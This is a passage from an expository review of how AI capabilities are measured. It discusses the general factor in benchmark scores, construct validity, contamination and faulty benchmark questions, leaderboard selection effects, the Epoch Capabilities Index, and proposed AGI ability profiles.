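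The figure depends on the choice of tests. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half of the variation on a wider set of benchmarks, which adds tasks such as operating a computer, playing games and interpreting video. That share is approximate because Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Even a wide set can't reveal weaknesses that all models share, because scores on a test that every model fails don't vary. An effective dimensionality near 1 therefore describes how models differ from one another, and their strengths and weaknesses may still differ from people's.

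Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, particularly to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

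Samples of eight and four are too small to establish this. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 in the group of eight and 0.43 in the group of four. The 95 per cent margin runs from 0.53 to 0.98 for the eight models, and from −0.91 to 0.98 for the four, which is almost the whole possible range. Krakauer also shuffled the scores to see what chance alone would produce. With eight models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component accounted for more than 61 per cent of the variation one time in twenty. Chance produces larger shares with four models, so 64 per cent is compatible with no general factor, and also with one as strong as before. He acknowledges that his significance test can't be run on four models and calls the result descriptive.

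He has somewhat better evidence for a smaller fall. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent in the earlier period to 77 per cent between April and September 2024, with seven models in each group. He considers this a real divergence between models, because progress over time has little effect within such short periods. But average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent. When models cluster near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if no model has specialised.

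Sha and Zhao offer some support for diversity at the top from larger groups of models. They sorted the leaderboard by overall score and calculated the effective dimensionality of 500 models at a time. It fell from 2.7 among the weakest to 1.4 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.5 among the strongest. They suspect that the developers of the leading models use more varied training methods. However, they compared models by rank and not by date.

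Krakauer also claims that models trade some abilities for others. After removing the general factor, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because the general factor was close to a plain average of the five scores. After it is removed, a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on another. For five tests, that alone gives an average correlation of about −1/4. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

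### Correlations that come from the sample

A strong general factor can appear even when no ability is general. Suppose developers improve chess and Welsh translation through entirely separate work and release four models a year. Among models released in the same year, a model's chess score doesn't help predict its Welsh score, but both scores rise by ten points each year. Each cell in the table gives a model's chess score, then its Welsh score.

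| Year | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 50, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 | 60, 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 60, 60 | 60, 70 | 70, 60 | 70, 70 | 0 |
| All years | | | | | 0.73 |

Across all twelve models the correlation is 0.73, and the first principal component accounts for 86 per cent of the variation. Release date alone explains the correlation, which disappears if an analyst subtracts each year's average from the scores.

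Krakauer made a similar correction to the real scores. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on individual benchmarks. The correction lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but probably doesn't create all of it. A straight-line correction is incomplete, because progress has been uneven and developers release large and small models in the same month.

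The same caution applies to Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A note on the method gives the two figures the other way round, but the gap is small either way.) So benchmarks from different fields rank models in much the same order. Epoch warns that a benchmark with scores for models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other that covers a long period, because models so far apart in time fall in a similar order on nearly every benchmark.

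Size also links the scores, because models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) tend to do better across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with size, while most of the abilities specific to one benchmark hardly did. Unlike release date, size may well be a real cause of ability, but developers choose it, so the correlations partly reflect which sizes they decided to build.

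Training data could have a similar effect. Developers use overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who gathers more of it gets more law, chemistry and programming at once, perhaps including some of the test questions. Models trained on more text would then do better in every subject even if they had no method of reasoning shared across subjects.

A large sample can also contain few independent observations, because many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models that other people have trained a little further, merged or compressed. If three base models, one weak, one average and one strong on every test, each had a hundred variants, an analyst would see 300 entries and a nearly perfect correlation, but would have only three independent observations. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that near-copies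 had little effect on them. But a filter that relies on names can miss two variants of the same base model if their names are different enough. Hardy and colleagues allowed for the dependence between variants when they estimated the effect of size, but not when they compared the six structures.

In Sha and Zhao's study, the correlation between two tests changed sign depending on which models were included. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlated at 0.50 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes. But when they adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 in the large sample and −0.63 in the small one, so something else about the choice of models must matter. Psychologists can at least draw people from a population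 they didn't design, whereas the population of AI models consists of whatever developers have chosen to build and submit.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch distinguishes two possible reasons for the general factor. On the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability that governs their performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves performance on all of them at once. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers with enough money improve them all. Similarly, rich cities tend to have both better museums and better sewers because they can pay for both.

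Either explanation would produce much the same table of benchmark scores, and the history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo's skill at Go was of no use for anything else. Language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. This general improvement from a single kind of training remains the best argument for a deep factor.

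The second component in Epoch's analysis suggests that ability is not fully general. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and completing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and act on a user's behalf. It had not invested similarly in mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at it. The component was only borderline in a parallel analysis, and Epoch regards it as weak evidence. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since a fully general ability would make much of that spending unnecessary.

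The results of Hardy and colleagues fit a mixture of the two explanations. Larger models did better on the general factor, as the deep explanation predicts, even though nobody adds parameters to improve one particular benchmark. But models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the ability specific to an instruction-following test and no better on the general factor, so at least some abilities can improve separately.

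To tell the explanations apart, Epoch suggests building a benchmark that measures something unusual, keeping it out of the training data, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation, because developers could not have worked on that ability separately. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks that the best models do badly on, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

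An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A developer could take two copies of one model, train only one on a narrow skill such as advanced mathematics, and then compare their scores on unrelated tasks. Size, release date and original training data could not explain a difference, because the copies would share all three. The general factor would be deep if the trained copy gained nearly as much on the unrelated tasks as in mathematics, and contingent if it gained only in mathematics. A result in between seems most likely, and the share of the gain that carried over would be more useful to know than the size of the first component. If little carries over, scores can still rise together for years, but only while developers have the money and data to improve each ability.

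## What does a benchmark ranking measure?

Factor analysts take the scores of AI models as given and ask how many abilities explain them. Most other people see these scores as a ranking. Turning a model's answers into a ranking takes several steps, and each can discard information or introduce errors.

### From single answers to a place in a table

Suppose two models take a test of 200 questions. A scoring rule marks each answer, usually by checking whether it matches a stored one. Model A gets 160 right and model B gets 154, so the table ranks A first with 80 per cent and B second with 77. The percentages don't show which questions each model answered correctly. If A alone solved 21 questions and B alone solved 15, the two have partly different strengths. A's lead is also weak evidence that it is better, because 36 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten.

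The ranking then discards the size of the gaps. A third model that scored 60 per cent would rank one place below B, just as B ranks one place below A, although it would trail B by 17 points and B trails A by only 3.

Individual scores can also be wrong before they are added up. A model may solve a problem but lose the mark because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that who had submitted a model explained about 9 per cent of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Some of that 9 per cent must reflect real differences in how contributors trained their models rather than error.

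### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Even a perfectly marked test may not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final number matches the reference answer. The benchmark's construct validity depends on how well the task and the metric represent the phenomenon.

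A benchmark can fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A developer who tests a model only on AIME problems won't learn how well it does arithmetic with large numbers, which language models often get wrong.

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers handle this link. They had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

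| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Where a paper did give a definition, the reviewers judged it contested in 47.8 per cent of cases. Researchers disagree, for example, about what counts as "reasoning", the most common phenomenon.

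These figures cover only what the papers reported, so a benchmark without reported evidence of validity may still be valid. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. The low rate of statistical testing is the most damaging result for rankings, because without a test nobody can tell a real lead from one like A's.

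Psychologists also check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. It should correlate strongly with tests of the same ability and less with tests of different abilities. AI benchmarks pass the first check more clearly than the second, since Epoch AI found that correlations within a category were only slightly higher than those between categories. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is strong in general, but weaker evidence that it is especially strong in mathematics.

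### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions from the test. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on huge collections of web text and many benchmarks are public. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment that used fresh questions similar to those in GSM8K. Models did significantly worse on them than on the originals, probably because the originals were in their training data.

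Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may regularly run benchmarks to track a model's performance while they build it. If they keep the changes that raise the score, they gradually fit their methods to the test, even if the model never sees a question in training.

Some benchmark problems also have faulty tests. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software faults, and automatic tests check each repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most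 84 per cent, however well it programmed. The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, and a model that has memorised the expected solution can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports errors in 43 per cent of the first version's questions in the three easier tiers and 40 per cent in the hardest. Epoch has since produced a second version, and it rescales scores from the first so that the highest possible score counts as 100 per cent. In the easier tiers, where 57 per cent of the questions were sound, a score of 40 per cent becomes 40/57, or about 70 per cent. This correction assumes that models get no marks on faulty questions, which is reasonable unless a model makes the same mistake as the answer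 key.

Faulty questions are especially likely to survive when organisers select questions for difficulty. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues collected questions from experts in many fields and rejected those that leading models of the time could answer. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and that the models solve 80 per cent of the 950 sound ones. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, because it marks correct answers to the faulty questions as wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 to about 21 per cent, and only careful human review can reduce it. For the same reason, the 59.4 per cent from OpenAI's audit is not a reliable estimate for the problems in SWE-bench Verified that models usually solve.

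The models of the day scored low on Humanity's Last Exam partly because its creators chose questions that those models got wrong. A later model that scores much higher has improved on those questions, but the earlier low scores did not measure how much the earlier models knew.

### Choosing which results to publish

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any request they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings much like Elo ratings in chess.

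*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, up to April 2025. It found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not necessarily the one customers could use.

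Picking the best of many results inflates a rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose all 27 were equally good and chance gave each rating a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions did differ, the company would also have found one that suits the Arena's visitors, which is a real advantage on the leaderboard but may not be elsewhere.

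Companies whose models appear more often also receive more of the visitors' requests and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent in total. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This shows how much a developer could gain from the data, but it doesn't show that any company used them this way. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their recommendation that the Arena publish every result, including private ones, is sensible regardless of who employs them.

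*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not how well models perform in long, consequential work. The evidence doesn't fully support the word "persuasive", since users may prefer an answer because it is correct. But users often can't tell whether an answer about an unfamiliar subject is correct, and a quick vote on one exchange is poor evidence of how well a model would do a task that takes days.

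### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A composite index gives each model one number, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also meant to compare models that have no useful test in common. This may be true of a model from 2023 and one from 2026, because benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two.

The index relies on overlaps between tests. If an old model took an easy test and a new model took a hard one, a middle model that took both links them. Epoch's data cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch takes each model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, leaves out models with fewer than four scores, and then rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, for instance, a score of 70 per cent becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60 per cent.

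The next step links the scores to a common scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The curve has the shape of a flattened S. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, and models far above or below it should all score close to 100 or 0.

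WeirdML, a test of programming for unusual machine-learning problems, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should therefore score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × (140 − 145.4))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.43) ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
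|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty more sharply, but over a narrower range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this trade-off. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive at that level and nowhere else. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

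Epoch doesn't know the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer program estimates them all together by finding the values that best fit the scores. The scores alone can't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave each C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes would give the same predicted scores. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all the other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used different units, in which GPT-5 scored 2.65.

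The estimates have ranges of plausible values that are wide compared with the gaps between neighbouring models. The table shows four estimates from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 146.9 to 153.7 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6 to 150.0 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |

All four ranges overlap, so the data don't establish the models' order. The index is much better at separating generations of models. In the original units, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap several times larger than the differences among the leading models.

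### Does the index have equal steps?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The two steps are equal in the sense that, on any one benchmark, the formula makes every 10-point gain multiply the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by the same number. But that number is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI, and neither figure measures how much more capable a model has become.

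The equality also depends on assuming that every benchmark has the same basic curve, but puzzles, chess problems and programming tasks need not share one. An analyst could stretch the top of the scale and redraw the curves to match. Every predicted score and ranking would stay the same, but steady progress would look like acceleration.

Researchers already have a stretched scale of this kind in the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 10 points would roughly quadruple it. If that relation held throughout and the rise from 100 to 110 took the time horizon from 1 minute to 4, the rise from 140 to 150 would take it from about 4 hours to 17. The second rise is the same size on the index but more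 than two hundred times larger in working time. Both scales measure the same models, so a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in the time horizon describe the same progress.

Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' annual gain almost doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units on their scale. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They also say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The models that led from late 2024 were reasoning models, so part of the faster rise may have occurred because the tests suited them. The change in the trend is still a reason to look for other evidence of acceleration.

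### People do not fit on the same scale

The ECI has no zero that means "no ability" and no point that means "human level". Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the scale as extra test-takers in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026). Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite. A single scale can't represent both patterns. If a person scores above 50 per cent on the puzzles and below 50 per cent on the science, the formula requires the science to be harder, while a model with the opposite scores requires the puzzles to be harder.

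To fit people and models on one scale, the researchers had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then restored those benchmarks and used four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed, and the calculation gave consistent scales only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. This is strong evidence against a single scale for people and machines, but much weaker evidence that four is the right number.

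### What happens when the tests change

The organisers of an index have to replace tests as models master them, and a new selection can change both scores and ranks. In a simple index that averages three tests, model A might score 95, 70 and 60, for an average of 75, and model B might score 95, 60 and 64, for an average of 73. The organisers then replace the first test, which both models have nearly mastered, with a harder one on which A scores 10 and B scores 25. A's average falls to 46.7 and B's to 49.7. B now leads, and both averages have dropped by more than 20 points, although neither model has changed.

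For this reason, a score from such an index means little without its version number. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, moved its Intelligence Index to version 4.3 in September 2026. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as tied for first with 53 points. A model that scored 53 on an earlier version would not necessarily match them.

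Epoch's method handles new tests better because it estimates how hard each one is, so adding a hard test doesn't lower every model's score. But the scores still depend on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in June 2026, compared with the later 59, and Epoch warns that a model's score may change without the model being retested. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

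Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index for single fields and shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. A model might have an ECI of 160 on mathematics but 155 overall, a difference larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and o3. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 for that field. A high rank in the general index is therefore only indirect evidence about a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems.

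### How well a single number predicts

Defenders of composite indices can accept most of these faults and still argue that one number is useful, first because errors cancel. If 16 benchmarks each have an independent error of 4 points, their average has an error of 1 point. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes a similar case for combining many imperfect tests. Hardy and colleagues found that the relation between a model's size and its score varied widely with circumstances such as the benchmark and the contributor. They rated the reliability of this relation at 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor.

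But averaging doesn't remove errors that the benchmarks share. If a developer's training data inflate all 16 scores by 4 points, the average is also 4 points too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail the best closed ones. Developers may also publish only their best scores. Epoch reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting other scores from independent leaderboards.

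The second argument is that a composite predicts results it wasn't built from. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict models' time horizons, fitting the relation on about 60 per cent of the models and testing it on the rest. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. The 18 single benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62 per cent. Six of them did better than the index, but each of those six had data for at most 13 models, about half as many as the index could use.

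This is good evidence that the index measures more than the quirks of its tests. The evidence is weaker than 85 per cent makes it appear, because release date inflates this correlation, as it does those between benchmarks. A harder test would compare models released in the same few months. Repeating the original test with today's index would be partly circular, because Epoch has since added time horizons to its benchmarks.

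On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index's predictions also accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in the scores that go into it. Some of the remaining errors match the component that Epoch named "Claudiness". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Someone who wants to know whether models have improved since 2023 can ignore these differences, but a company choosing between two leading models for a particular job has reason to test both on samples of its own work.

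## Where do present systems stand above and below people?

An ability profile can show that an AI model answers chemistry questions better than most chemists and still does worse than most adults on an unfamiliar puzzle. A single score can rank two models, but it can't show this unevenness. Researchers have built profiles in several ways, and each time they had to decide which abilities to include, how to weight the tests and what to expect of a person.

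### Ten abilities worth ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) test whether a system matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which merges Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities with an older theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. They adapted tests for people into tasks for each ability and made each ability worth 10 points. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

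| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, since it had to relearn the context in every interaction. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only the two models in the table, so the table does not describe the best current systems.

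Psychologists derived the underlying theory from a century of factor analysis on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. But it separates the theory from later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

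They also chose the weights themselves. They counted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights vary within an ability. In hearing, for instance, speech recognition is worth 4 of the 10 points and musical judgement is worth 1. People grade the answers by hand, so two graders may give the same model different totals.

A score of 100 is a higher standard than "well-educated" suggests. It requires mastery of everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a musical beat, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a college degree would not be enough. Many graduates would therefore score below 100, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it had 57 per cent of an ordinary adult's ability.

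The total also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90 per cent for speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything it learns. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where each x is the share of the marks that a system gets for one ability. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give weak scores more influence. GPT-5's total is 57 per cent when p is 1 and 49 per cent when p is 0.5. As p approaches 0, the total falls to zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. By combining the results for a range of values of p, the paper arrives at about 24 per cent for GPT-5, compared with 58 per cent in the first version of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that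 a simple total could mislead people, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system can pass a test without having the ability people would use to pass it. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very long text to reread, and for unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. This prediction can be tested, and if a model with good notes did finish such tasks, its lack of human-like memory would matter much less.

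### A profile with no total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is concerned with what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. Its researchers drew on psychology and neuroscience to choose ten faculties:

- perception
- generation of text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
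- problem solving
- social cognition

Two of the ten abilities on DeepMind's list, problem solving and social cognition, combine the other eight. The list overlaps only partly with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who made speed a tenth of general intelligence. DeepMind would report speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind also lists metacognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat as a separate ability.

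DeepMind proposes giving a system a percentile for each faculty, the share of a human sample that it outperforms. A system could be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition. These percentiles aren't combined into a total, so there is no need to weight reasoning against memory. Weights are still needed within each faculty, for example to combine tests of sight, hearing and text into a single score for perception. DeepMind leaves the method open, suggesting either a simple aggregate or a statistical model of the type behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

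Deciding what counts as part of the system is also hard. If a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. DeepMind still prefers to test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. It accepts that a model's measured intelligence will then depend on the software around it, much as a person with a calculator would seem better at arithmetic.

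The framework has not yet produced a profile of a real system. DeepMind illustrates it with three hypothetical profiles and says researchers lack good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When the company announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026, it also launched a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to get outside researchers to build the missing tests.

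### Rating the questions first

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, starts by rating questions rather than systems. The ADeLe Team, which published the method in *Nature* in 2026, chose 18 scales based on theories from psychology. The scales cover abilities and knowledge, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale that describes what a question demands at each level, from 0 to 5 and above. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is at level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is at level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex machine is at level 5.

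The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks against the rubrics, and compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half of the questions right, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Because the rubrics fix the levels, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

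A statistical program learns from a model's past answers how much each of the 18 scales matters, so the team did not have to choose weights. The program then predicts whether the model will answer a new question correctly. On types of task it had not seen, it scored from 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of scales matters little if the predictions are good. This is a better defence than an appeal to human psychology, because anyone can check a prediction against a model's answers. But it applies only to the kinds of task in the test, and the first version of ADeLe has no images, tools or long projects.

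The team also used the ratings to check construct validity, comparing the abilities that the creators of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with those the questions required. For nine benchmarks, including a set of questions from the American college-entrance exam, the two lists had nothing in common. The largest overlap was 40 per cent, for a science benchmark.

Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the ADeLe scores of 21 models to compare AI with schoolchildren. They estimated the pupils' level from 183 questions in an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best models overtook a pupil at about the 80th percentile on all seven groups of scales where a comparison was possible. The best models have since passed level 5 on every group. Level 5 means graduate study for knowledge of an academic subject, and at least 16 hours of skilled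 work for the length of a task. No question in the set is rated above level 5, so the highest scores are extrapolations. The 21 models do not include any version of Claude.

ADeLe can also attribute a weakness to the wrong ability. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology. A model that is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no biology will probably fail it. ADeLe counts each question only toward the scale on which it is most demanding, so the failure lowers the model's mathematics score and does not change its biology score. The more uneven a model's real abilities are, the more often this can happen.

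### Nine groups of people on four scales

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had earlier added people to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a single scale. It warned that "expert level" on that scale meant only matching experts' accuracy on closed-ended benchmark questions. The Lab's four-scale model of September 2026 divides people into nine groups: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students.

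The model gives each test-taker four abilities, written θ, and each benchmark four loadings, written λ, which determine how much each ability counts. If d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from random guessing, then

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

A hypothetical example with two abilities shows how the formula allows for opposite strengths. Suppose a person has an ability of 2 for puzzles and −0.5 for science, and an AI model has −1 and 1.5. The puzzle test has loadings of 2 on puzzle ability and 0.2 on science ability, and guessing earns nothing. The science test has loadings of 0.2 and 2, and each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent. Both tests have a difficulty of 1.

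| Test-taker | Puzzle test | Science test |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 38% |
| AI model | 6% | 89% |

However, because the formula adds abilities together, a large strength can make up for any weakness. Critics raised the same objection to the average used by Hendrycks and colleagues. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

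Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, or about six per test-taker. People without special training mostly took easy tests and experts took hard ones, so there are few shared tests from which to estimate the gap between them. Some human scores also come from very few people. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the skilled generalist's score comes from a computer-science doctoral student who doesn't especially like mathematics, and the expert's comes from a three-time olympiad gold medallist.

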